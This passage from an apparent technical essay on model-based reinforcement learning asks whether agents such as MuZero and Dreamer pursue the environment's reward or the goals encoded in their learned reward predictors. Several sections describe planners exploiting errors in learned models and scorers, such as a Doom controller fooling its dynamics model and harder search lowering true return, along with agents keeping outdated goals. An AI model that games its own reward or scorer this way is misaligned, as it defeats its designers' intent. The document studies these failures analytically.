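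Branwen's evidence about style of play counts against the idea that AlphaZero wants pieces or territory. It is weaker evidence that search is responsible, because a value function trained only on wins and losses would also favour a safe win, even without search. Winning is also on Turner's list of things the agent might have come to value, so he and Branwen disagree less about AlphaZero than they seem to.

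In an earlier discussion, Byrnes noted that planners usually judge imagined futures with a learned value function, not an external reward function, and he expects much more capable planners to do the same. It is hard to see how a designer could write a rule that scores an idea as vague as inventing a new kind of microscope, but a learned function could score it. Byrnes thinks we cannot assume that the value function will eventually match the environment's reward in a world that keeps changing, has far too many possible actions to try, and is full of steps that nobody can undo.

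### What search adds to MuZero

One way to apply Turner's criterion is to remove the search and measure how much performance drops. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the original MuZero algorithm on eight tasks. These were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies.

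MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to produce the policy network's targets, and to choose moves at test time. The first use determines the experience it gathers. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off separately. Agents that did not use search to produce policy targets looked one step ahead instead, and agents that did not use search to choose moves sampled them from the policy network. On their scale, a randomly initialised policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

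| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Policy targets and moves during training | 90.3% |
| Policy targets, moves during training, and moves at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes during training. In a separate comparison, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points over acting straight from the policy network, and only two of the eight tasks gained a great deal: Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Without search, the agent doesn't use predicted rewards to choose its actions, so 7.4 points is roughly the most that the reward predictor can add to a trained agent's score when it acts. This supports Turner's description of where the strength lies. It is weaker evidence about control, because even where search improves little on a policy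 that already plays well, a search with a different reward predictor might choose very different moves. Hamrick and colleagues did not test this.

Search did not have to be deep to help in training. Hamrick and colleagues found that capping the tree at one, two, three or five steps made little difference in most tasks, and that two steps were enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go. If reward is constant and γ = 0.997, predicted rewards make up only 0.6% of the return estimated by a two-step search. Such a search can still teach the policy a lot, because it compares the states that different actions lead to, mostly using the value function.

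More search could also lower scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the normal agent's. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors building up in the learned model may be the cause. When they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which gave the search correct transitions and rewards, the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, though the simulator also gave the agent information not shown on the screen, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

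The largest failure came from plain breadth-first search, which tries every action and ignores the policy prior. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five moves once and pick the one that leads to the highest value. An agent that did this played much worse than one that just followed its policy network. It played badly even with the real simulator, when the value function was the only learned part it used, so the fault was in the values. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function has large errors for moves the agent rarely makes, because its training data contains few of them. The policy prior normally hides both these errors and untested reward predictions.

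Search also fails to make up for a policy that does not fit the situation. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and hurt beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped somewhat more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

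### Predicted rewards on unfamiliar paths

In most of these experiments, much of the score comes from the value function, so they reveal little about the reward predictor alone. He and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Then they took states the agents had reached, picked a sequence of actions, and compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for those actions with the rewards the environment gave. They call the difference a value error, but it leaves out the value function and so consists entirely of errors in predicted reward. Some of these errors may come from the transition model, when it gives the predictor a latent state that no longer matches the real situation.

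For an agent's own behaviour, the predictions were almost exact a few steps ahead and got steadily worse up to the training horizon, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted reward, and this pattern seemed to grow stronger during training.

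They also used a model saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate when evaluating the better policies that came later. This limits planning, because an agent will not find a better policy by searching longer if its predicted rewards do not favour that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

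In the last experiment, He and colleagues used only predicted reward for scoring. They removed the value function from the search and estimated each leaf's value by playing random actions in the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. In one condition they also replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for every action. This free search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the real environment as its model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

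With the policy prior restored, searching with the learned model beat using the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the paths that the search explored with the prior had smaller errors in predicted reward than those it explored without it, which may explain why the prior matters so much.

He and colleagues found that full MuZero did substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training, which seems at odds with the 7.4 points that Hamrick and colleagues measured. Part of the explanation may be that Hamrick and colleagues tested agents at the end of long training, when the policy network had learned most of what the search could teach it. He and colleagues note that some of the gain could come from the value function at the leaves of the search tree and not from the model. They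 speculate that the model mainly helps MuZero represent values and policies better, and only secondarily helps it plan.

All of this concerns the 2020 algorithm. He and colleagues warn that their findings do not extend directly to agents that train the model with additional losses, as some later relatives of MuZero do. Guei and colleagues used two such losses. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder to all five models to turn latent states back into boards and screens. For the Atari games, they also added a loss that pulled imagined latent states towards those encoded from real frames. Their models are therefore close variants of MuZero, and they played about as well as models without a decoder.

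Decoded board positions stayed accurate for several imagined steps but were blurred by about the 20th. Decoded Atari screens were less accurate, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not recover the ball even from a latent state encoded from the real screen. In Pong, the errors in predicted reward rose in regular spikes because the model predicted the reward for a point at a slightly wrong step. This timing error changes the return very little at γ = 0.997, but it matters if we infer the agent's ends from the steps at which its predictor places reward.

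Guei and colleagues explain the good play of an agent with such a poor model by the averaging in the search. A leaf's estimated value is its true value μ plus an error δ, and the average over n visits is

average = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Positive and negative errors tend to cancel out when averaged. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much more accurate than single estimates. In Pong, the averages were no better because the model consistently erred in one direction, but the error stayed within a narrow range.

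Prediction errors cancel only if they vary across simulations. If the reward predictor always outputs 0.5 for a coin that pays 1, every simulation that reaches the coin repeats the error, and the agent stays in room A however long it searches. Systematic errors like this remain after a long search, and they are also the errors that look most like a different set of ends.

Guei and colleagues examined Gomoku searches that ran past the end of the game. In one tree, White completed five in a row on an imagined move after Black had already won, but the value still favoured Black. Values stayed accurate for about 10 steps beyond the end, so the value function had evidently learned to treat the game as decided.

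The effect of adding simulations again depended on the game. Play in Go and Gomoku kept improving, Pong stayed at its best score throughout, and Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse after thousands of simulations. So Branwen's picture of a search that corrects the network as the search grows fits the two board games, where MuZero has no working reward predictor. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where it does have one, a large enough search makes the agent act on its model's errors.

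### Values in the way an agent divides up its options

In all these experiments, MuZero's behaviour depended heavily on which futures the search compared, as well as on the scores it gave them. An agent that plans has to divide the world into situations and options, which Aronowitz (2024) calls its state space, before it can score any of them. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that people's values are found partly in how they make this division.

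The main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether meat is kept separate from dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have chosen a different lunch. On the usual view, Masha has secular values and an out-of-date way of describing the world. Aronowitz thinks that she is ambivalent and in a sense still cares about the old rules.

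Aronowitz contrasts two accounts of how a state space relates to values. On the "mere reflection" account, the state space can be evidence of what an agent values, but the values themselves are in the rewards. On the "partial constitution" account, the state space is part of what it is for the agent to value things.

Mere reflection suits an artificial agent that has to get out of hedge mazes quickly. Its designers first fix the reward, which is high for escaping and slightly negative for time spent. Then they choose the state space that works best for that reward, using a formula from work on how people simplify problems in order to plan:

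value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

A coarse grid with four possible moves might be enough for finding a route through the maze, and a detailed three-dimensional scene would add computation without improving the route. An agent that trims the hedges would need to represent their height, and one that clears the paths would need to represent the weight of the obstacles. Someone shown only the three state spaces could probably guess which agent had which job. But the rewards, the mazes and the computation required already determined everything in the state spaces. Aronowitz says that reward here has causal priority, since the state space was chosen to suit it, and informational priority, since knowing the reward tells us as much as we can know about the state space.

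In people, both kinds of priority fail. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which native French speakers watching a video tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, while German speakers did not, in line with how the two languages use verbs of motion. Masha's question about meat and dairy comes from values she has given up. Neither division follows from what the person now finds rewarding, but both have causes we can make sense of. Requiring such a cause rules out trivial cases, such as using a nursery rhyme to pick between two equally good divisions.

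MuZero's latent states are much closer to the hedge-maze agent's. Training shapes them only through errors in predicting reward, value and policy, and the targets for all three derive from reward. The network's random starting point also affects how it encodes a situation, but this influence is incidental. So the latent states reflect reward. In the maze agent, designers fixed the reward predictor first and then fitted the latent states to it, whereas MuZero learns both together from the environment's reward signal.

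Another of Aronowitz's cases supports the same conclusion. Of the options he considers, Hamza always chooses the one that is best for birds. But when he buys windows, he compares single with double panes, although he knows that visible coatings make far more difference to birds. On the reward account, Hamza has divided the options badly and should divide them differently. If state spaces are part of valuing, he is ambivalent about birds and could resolve the conflict by changing either how he divides the options or what he finds rewarding. In MuZero, if the latent state merges two situations that bring different rewards, training always adjusts the network to separate them and never changes the reward function.

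A closer parallel to Masha would be a MuZero agent whose designers train it to fetch coins and then start rewarding lamps instead. For a while its latent states would still record in detail where the coins are, but this alone would hardly affect its behaviour once the reward predictor output 0 for coins. Masha's old question matters because it determines which lunches she considers, and in MuZero the policy prior guides which actions the search considers. Until new experience retrained the prior, it would keep directing the search towards coins, and few simulations would explore ways to reach lamps. If any part of MuZero retains old values as Masha does, the policy prior is a better candidate than the latent state.

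Most of what Dreamer's latent states contain is shaped by reconstructing the observation, not by reward, so reward lacks causal priority. But Aronowitz also requires the independent source to be substantially informative about what the agent values, and a general description of a scene does not favour one goal over another. Aronowitz gives a similar example of someone who represents a video game by default as a grid of pixels.

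So by Aronowitz's criteria, neither agent's latent states add values of their own while its reward function stays the same. But they do help determine what the predictor's numbers are about. A reward predictor assigns a number to each code, and an output of 1 is about coins only because the encoder gives coins the code that receives a 1. If someone altered the encoder so that buttons received the same code, the agent would cross the building for a button, whatever room the button was in, even though the reward predictor had not changed. By the alteration test, the agent's ends would have changed.

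## When predicted reward and the environment's reward differ

A learned reward predictor can differ from the environment's reward even if nobody rewires the encoder. Some rewards are hard to predict, and some designers deliberately train the predictor on altered rewards. Planning favours plans that the predictor overrates, and the reward function can change after the predictor has learned it. The agent's resulting goal depends on which of these caused the difference.

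### Rewards that the predictor misses

In many tasks, a large reward arrives on a single step that looks almost the same as the steps around it. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that earns its reward when a block first touches a bin. Even a person has trouble picking out the right step from the camera's angle. The paper compares the rewards DreamerV3 predicted with the rewards it received on four tasks.

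| Task | What the agent has to do | Large rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDesk | Push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order | 300 for each |
| Hand | Turn a block in a robot hand to a series of orientations | 300 for each |
| Earthmoving | Pick up rocks with a wheel loader and dump them in a truck | For rocks picked up and rocks dumped |
| Crafter | Collect, place and craft items | 1 for each of 22 achievements, the first time only |

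The predictor missed many of the large rewards. In RoboDesk it did not reliably predict the reward for the second task, and the agent learned the first task but did not progress beyond it. In Earthmoving it missed the rewards for dumping, and the agent often dropped its rocks outside the truck. Lee and colleagues regard Crafter as fully observable and deterministic, yet the predictor missed most of its rewards too.

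One proposed explanation for the omissions is the way a squared-error loss treats timing. Suppose that the coin's reward of 1 arrives on one step of a long sequence. A predictor that outputs 1 a step too late is wrong on two steps, for a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. A predictor that outputs 0 throughout is wrong on only one, for an error of 1, so ignoring the coin has a lower loss than predicting it one step late. But if the predictor had learned only that the reward was equally likely to come on either of two steps, its best output would be 0.5 on both, for an error of 0.5, and the total predicted reward would be correct. The loss therefore explains why a predictor would not output 1 on any one step, but not why it leaves the reward out altogether.

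The rarity of large rewards explains part of the remaining difference. When Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those that contained a large reward, the RoboDesk agent improved. Larger reward predictors had almost no effect, and changing the loss did not help. Training on absolute error made the agent much worse, which is unsurprising because the output that minimises absolute error is the median, and the median of a reward that arrives less than half the time is 0.

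An agent with such a predictor pursues only some of the designer's ends. In RoboDesk, imagined rollouts score no higher when the second block falls off the table, so the agent has no reason to push it. The omission does the most harm when the agent learns about reward only through the predictor. Lee and colleagues describe a DreamerV3 whose critic learns only from predicted rewards, whereas the version Hafner and colleagues published in 2025 also trains its critic on real ones.

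### Rewards that designers move or add

DreamSmooth addresses this by spreading each reward over time. After every episode, Lee and colleagues replace each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it, using weights that sum to 1, and store only the result. With equal weights over nine steps, a single reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 0.11. Predicting a reward a step early or late then adds little to the predictor's loss. But the agent learns only from the smoothed rewards, so its predictions are wrong by design about when the reward comes.

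Smoothing the stored rewards, with either equal weights or weights that fall off gradually on both sides, helped agents learn faster and better than plain DreamerV3 on three of the four tasks: RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. It changed little on Atari games and standard control tasks, where reward is easier to predict. Lee and colleagues changed only the stored rewards, so the gains are good evidence that reward prediction had been holding DreamerV3 back.

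In Crafter, by contrast, the smoothed predictor registered rewards on the right step more often for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached, but the agents with these two kinds of smoothing played worse than plain DreamerV3. The two-room building suggests why. Suppose that smoothing moves half of the coin's reward to the step before. After discounting, the predictor learns 0.45 for going to room B and 0.5 for taking the coin, so the total is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. This is halfway to the twin building, where the move itself brings the reward. If the coin is missing, an imagined trip to room B still scores 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 for staying. With three quarters of the reward on the move, the trip would score 0.675, and the agent would go to room B even though it is empty.

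When smoothing moves reward only to later steps, the reward for a step depends on what has already happened, which a latent state can record. Lee and colleagues proved that this kind of smoothing leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the state includes the history. When smoothing moves reward to earlier steps, the reward depends on what the agent does afterwards, which no latent state can contain, and they note that there is no such guarantee. In Crafter, they compared three windows of equal weights. The agent played best with the window that used only past rewards, next best with the symmetric one, and worst with the one that used only future rewards. Predictors that had to anticipate reward also output large rewards where there were none.

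An agent with backward-looking smoothing therefore has the same final ends as before, because it ranks complete futures as the real rewards do. Only the timing of the predicted reward has changed. Forward-looking smoothing can make the agent choose an empty room over a sure reward, but the 0.675 predicted for the move stands for a coin that the agent usually finds there. The agent is wrong about what will follow from entering the room, and a few trips without a coin would shrink the error.

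*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that even a perfectly accurate reward predictor can be useless to a planner. Suppose that a robot earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 for everything else, and that its planner samples hundreds of short action sequences. If none of them reaches the goal, every predicted reward is 0. If the value function also cannot yet tell good states from bad ones, the planner is choosing its best sequences at random.

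Li and colleagues therefore train the predictor on a shaped reward:

shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ (phi) assigns a number to every state, and SLOPE takes this potential from the agent's own value function. In the ideal case, the potential equals the true value, which is 0.9 for room A, 1 for room B and 0 once the episode has ended.

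| Action | Real reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room A | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4 |
| Go to room B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Take the coin | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Leave room B without the coin | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Every right move now brings a reward of 0 and every mistake brings a penalty, so the planner can tell them apart by looking one step ahead. The potentials along any complete plan cancel, except for the one at the start, so every plan from room A loses exactly 0.9. This loss doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this form of shaping preserves the best policy for any fixed potential. The potential in SLOPE changes as the value function is trained, so the guarantee applies to each version separately.

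Someone who inferred the agent's ends from the shaped predictor would get them badly wrong, because the coin has the same predicted reward as the walk to it and nothing in the table identifies the coin as the goal. Yet the agent ranks complete futures as the real rewards do, so it has the same ends, and the shaped predictor guides it toward them better. The drawback is that the shaped predictor mixes ends with means. If somebody moves the coin to another room, a plain predictor can keep its output for the coin, but a shaped predictor has to relearn its output for going to room B, which depends on where the coin is.

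After about an hour of training on a real robot arm, SLOPE succeeded in all 20 trials at pressing a button and in 65% of trials at both pushing and grasping a cube. MoDem, a comparable agent that also learns from demonstrations but predicts the plain reward, succeeded in 65%, 15% and 35%. Scaling the potential up too far made SLOPE worse. In theory no fixed potential can change the best policy, but an agent whose predictions are only approximately right can evidently still learn a worse one.

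SLOPE's other ingredient, an optimistic value function, does change what the agent pursues. In training, underestimates get a weight of 0.55 and overestimates get 0.45. The caretaker's coin is in room B half the time, so with these weights, and ignoring the shaping, the room would be valued at 0.55 instead of 0.5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its value would be 0.6, and going would be worth 0.54, more than the 0.5 for staying. The agent would then take a gamble that the real rewards do not justify. In the experiments, 0.55 worked best and much stronger optimism lowered performance. Li and colleagues warn that scaling the potential aggressively could encourage risky behaviour in hazardous places that the agent has not visited.

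For comparison, the experiments included three agents that receive a bonus for novel or hard-to-predict situations. The bonus was part of the reward that the predictor learned, and unlike a potential, it does not cancel along a plan. Such an agent has an extra end, since it will give up some task reward to reach something unfamiliar. Two of the three bonuses helped a great deal on a pick-and-place task. On a peg-insertion task, which leaves little room for error, all three agents did worse than the same agent without a bonus.

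### Errors that planning picks out

Planning adds its own bias, even when the predictor is right on average, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each truly worth 1.0, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the 100 predictions is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the chosen plan has a predicted reward of about 1 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 but an actual reward of 1.0.

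| Plans compared | Average predicted worth of the chosen plan | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 1.0 |

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It does no harm here, because all the plans are equally good. But if we add one plan that is truly worth 1.3 and that the predictor scores exactly right, the planner chooses it only if none of the other 100 predictions exceeds 1.3, which happens about once in a thousand times. Otherwise the agent gets 1.0 instead of 1.3.

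Random errors in predicted reward vary from plan to plan, so they do not give the agent a new end. But when an error is tied to a certain kind of state, a planner that searches harder reaches that kind of state more often. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested this on simulated robots whose planners scored plans with networks trained on preferences between behaviours. These networks stand in for the reward function and do not predict a reward signal, but the planners use them as they would use a reward predictor.

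Harder search lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. When a perfect scorer replaced the learned one, harder search maintained or raised the return on all tasks but one, so the learned scorers were the main problem. Scorers trained on 300 human labels lost their usefulness fastest. The planner varied a plan copied from an imitation of good behaviour, and the variation itself usually lowered the true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations. Choosing the best-scored variant recovered only part of this loss. On the window task, variation lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and choosing the best-scored variant raised it by 0.7 to 1.0.

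The historical case of a planner exploiting its model's errors comes from a learned copy of the video game Doom. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three networks. One compressed each frame into a short code, another predicted the next code, and a very small controller chose the actions. The player had to dodge fireballs, and the score was the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. The predictive network also forecast whether the player would die on the next step. Since every step survived counted equally, this forecast served as a reward predictor.

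Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a weakness they reported: "our agent can easily find an adversarial policy that can fool our dynamics model". In some imagined games, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. Such a policy fails in the real game, usually because it leads to situations missing from the model's training data.

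*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) addressed these failures by making the learned game more random, so that no trick worked reliably. A controller trained in this harder version survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, well above the 750 that counted as solving the task. The death forecast had correctly rewarded survival, but the model mispredicted which actions would achieve it. The earlier failures therefore do not suggest that the controller had come to pursue something other than survival.

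Later research has mostly followed this case and studied errors in the transitions. *RENEW* (2026), for example, defines model exploitation as the discovery of transitions that the model gets wrong, and does not consider predicted rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a broader definition: a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true transitions imply the reverse. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. It also derives a horizon within which a planner can avoid a milder form of exploitability.

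Some agents show little difference between predicted and earned returns. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) added planning at every step to a Dreamer agent and compared the two. On Acrobot Swingup, in three training runs with ten test episodes each, they call the differences "quite small". They suggest this is because the model predicts only a short way ahead and replanning at each step makes up for its errors. Their planner also searches very little. It compares five plans and makes one small improvement to each, using 75 calls to the world model per decision, against 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planner. The measurement covers a single task on which the agent scored about 147 out of a possible 1,000, so it is weak evidence about agents that search more extensively or earn high rewards.

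### Errors in imagined states

The Doom controller's trick depended on errors in imagined states, which add to any errors in the reward predictor. A predictor that is right about every real situation still outputs the wrong reward if the model gives it a state the agent would never have reached. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a bound that separates the two sources of error. They prove it for models whose states are networks of linked items, such as the tools and tasks of a software agent, but the reasoning is general.

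Suppose that each imagined step adds an error of at most ε (epsilon) to the state, and that the error already present grows by a factor of ρ (rho) per step. After k steps the state is off by at most

ε(1 + ρ + … + ρᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose also that a unit of error in the state changes the real reward by at most L, and that the predictor's own error is at most δ (delta) for any state. The predicted reward at step k is then off by at most L times the state error, plus δ. The planner may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one, so the errors count double. Adding them up over H steps, and leaving out two constants to do with how one measures the state error, gives

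lost return ≤ 2L Σ γᵏε(1 + ρ + … + ρᵏ⁻¹) + 2δ Σ γᵏ

where both sums run from k = 0 to H − 1. The following figures use ε = δ = 0.01, L = 1, ρ = 1.1 and γ = 0.997.

| Imagined steps | Largest loss from errors in imagined states | Largest loss from the predictor's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 3.25 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 25.2 | 0.57 |

When an agent plans one step ahead, only the reward predictor's errors matter, because it starts from a real state. At 15 steps, the length of Dreamer's rollouts, errors in the imagined states could do eleven times as much damage as the predictor's errors. These are worst cases, and the errors in a real model may partly cancel. In Song and Cai's experiments, planners lost much more return at 32 steps than at one with every type of network.

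The bound also assumes a limit on the predictor's error in every state. Training only keeps the error small on average over the states the agent has visited. A planner that moves towards overrated states will find the states where the error is largest, so a low average error gives little protection.

### When the reward function changes

A predictor that was accurate at the end of training can become wrong later. Suppose the designer of the two-room building lowers the coin's reward from 1 to 0. If the agent keeps learning and its predictor moves halfway towards each new reward, it makes one more trip. Its predicted reward for the coin then falls to 0.5, which makes going worth 0.45, so the agent stays in room A from then on.

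Dreamer would take longer, because it also trains on old experience. Suppose its replay buffer contains 900 records of a coin that gave a reward of 1, training samples all records equally often, and the latent state doesn't distinguish the old coin from the new one. After n trips to the worthless coin, the predictor outputs 900 / (900 + n). Going looks better than staying until this output falls below 0.56, which takes 720 trips.

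Continued learning corrects overrated steps better than underrated ones, because the agent tends to take the former and avoid the latter. If the designer restores the coin's reward to 1 while the predictor outputs 0.5 for it, the agent stays in room A and collects no evidence of the change, so the predictor stays wrong unless the agent explores.

Without further learning, the predictor never changes. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) trained DreamerV3 agents, stopped the learning, and let the world model keep predicting 16 steps ahead while a separate program compared its predictions with events. When they raised gravity by 50% but kept the reward function the same, a simulated walker fell to its knees and kept trying to get up. The error in predicted reward rose clearly, but the agent did not use this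 error. The comparison is meant to let engineers trigger a safeguard such as an emergency stop.

Reward error can also fail to rise when an agent is disturbed. When Domberg and Schildbach hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the error in its predicted observations rose sharply, while the error in its predicted reward fell slightly. The drone earned reward for approaching its next waypoint, so the effect of a hit on the reward error depended on where the drone was.

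An agent that learns only from recorded data, as Dreamer 4 does, is like the frozen agent from the start. If the coin stopped giving reward after the recordings ended, the agent would keep fetching it indefinitely. It would also keep any overestimate of reward that its planner had found.

### A false belief or a different end

An agent may fetch a coin worth 0 because its predictor still outputs 1. We could describe the agent as wanting reward and having a false belief about where to get it, or as wanting the coin, which the environment no longer rewards. Both descriptions fit the trip itself, but they have different implications for what should happen afterwards. If the agent has a false belief, it should give up that belief when it meets evidence against it, whereas an agent that wants the coin has no such belief to correct.

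By this test, the agent that keeps learning looks mistaken. When it receives a reward of 0, the predictor's output falls and the agent stops going, which is the belief-like direction of fit. But Byrnes's demon would produce the same sequence by editing a desire. The way the correction happens favours the desire interpretation, at least for Dreamer and MuZero. They never set out to check a doubtful reward, so their predictors are corrected only when they pursue the reward for other reasons.

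The frozen agent never corrects itself, and it is better described as having a different end than as having a false belief about reward. Someone with amnesia may also be unable to correct a false belief, such as that a shop which closed years ago is still open, but the error matters to them because they still want to buy bread there. The frozen agent receives a reward of 0, and nothing in it uses that number. To predict what it will do next, in this building or another, one needs its predictor and not the reward function. On Butlin's account, which ties goals to the history of learning, the agent is still failing at its goal, but that judgement is about how the agent came to be and doesn't help to predict where it will go.

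*Goodhart in the Planner* suggests a way to apply the test without waiting for the agent to learn. The paper reports how the scorer rated the episodes the robot carried out as search became more intensive and the true return fell. On a drawer task, with scorers trained on synthetic labels, the rating rose sharply. The agent was improving by the only standard it had, as an agent with a different end would. On another task, and with human labels, the rating fell too. Plans that had scored well in advance no longer did so when the robot carried them out and replanned along the way. That agent was failing by its own standard, so its error was a false expectation about its plans.

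Some planners allow for errors in their own scores without correcting them. Spieler and Behnke use five value networks in some of their agents and subtract a penalty from a plan's score when the networks disagree. On a task of making a simulated dog run, greater disagreement tended to accompany larger errors in value, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.68. The penalty lets uncertainty affect the choice of plan, which would not happen if the agent wanted only the highest predicted score. But the agent avoids uncertain plans, so it never finds out whether they were good. In the example of the two rooms, it would avoid an uncertain coin, whereas an agent that aimed at reward itself would sometimes go and look.

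If an agent that still learns and a frozen copy of it both set out for the worthless coin, they make the same comparison with the same predictor and pursue the same end on that trip. Later, the copy goes back for the coin, while the learning agent's ends follow the reward function, with a delay that depends on how much old experience it replays and how often it tries the steps it underrates.

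## Replacing the reward predictor and keeping the world model

A frozen agent keeps fetching a worthless coin because nothing changes its reward predictor. An engineer could replace the predictor and leave the rest of the world model alone. If the agent then pursued whatever the new predictor scored highly, in any layout of the building, then by the alteration test its ends would be encoded in the predictor. Researchers do this because a world model takes a lot of training, and they want to use it for more than one task.

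### Plan2Explore

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, a version of Dreamer that learns its world model before it has a task. In place of a task reward, it uses the disagreement among five small networks, trained alongside the world model, that each predict the encoding of the next image from a latent state and an action. The five start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so their predictions diverge on unfamiliar steps. The variance among these predictions is the reward for an imagined step. An actor and critic learn in imagination to maximise this reward, the agent carries out the resulting behaviour, and all the networks train on the new experience.

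When the reward is the networks' disagreement, a step stops being rewarding once the agent has learned what follows from it, even if the outcome is random. The caretaker's coin is in room B half the time, so all five networks end up predicting the average of the two outcomes, and their disagreement falls to zero. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors would keep returning to room B, because the coin's location is unpredictable.

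After exploration, Sekar and colleagues give the agent a reward function for a task. The agent uses it to label its stored experience, trains a new reward predictor on the labels, and trains a new actor and critic on imagined rollouts that this predictor scores. In the two-room building, the explorer would have learned where "go" leads without favouring the coin. Using the same world model, the new actor learns to go if the new predictor outputs 1 for the coin and to stay if it outputs 0.

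The researchers tested this on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that have to balance, reach or run, with camera images as the only input. The highest possible score is 1,000.

| Experience | Plan2Explore | Random exploration | Dreamer, rewarded throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million steps without reward, none with it (20 tasks) | 564 | 342 | 695 |
| 1 million steps without reward, then 150,000 with it (8 tasks) | 644 | 155 | 700 |

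Dreamer had the same total number of steps in each row, all of them with reward. In the first row, data from random actions was already enough to reach about half of Dreamer's score, and Plan2Explore closed 63% of the remaining gap. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged body hop, by 433 to 337, but scored 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged one walk.

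Sekar and colleagues also tried the replacement on a Dreamer agent that had collected its data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. With new rewards for running backward or flipping over, it did about as well as an agent that had explored at random. This was probably because the model had seen little except forward running and could not simulate a flip reliably, rather than because the old end had survived somewhere in the agent. An agent whose model wrongly puts a wall in front of room B fails to fetch the coin for the same reason.

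### Later tests with DreamerV3

If reward signals shape the world model during exploration, it may retain some of the old task after the reward predictor is removed. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, prevented this by blocking the task reward from updating the world model or the exploration policy. They compared 24 ways of rewarding exploration, all on DreamerV3. On 25 control tasks with readings from the simulated body as input, many of the 24 matched an agent trained on the task reward from the start. On Craftax, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, with images as input, the best reached 51% of that agent's score.

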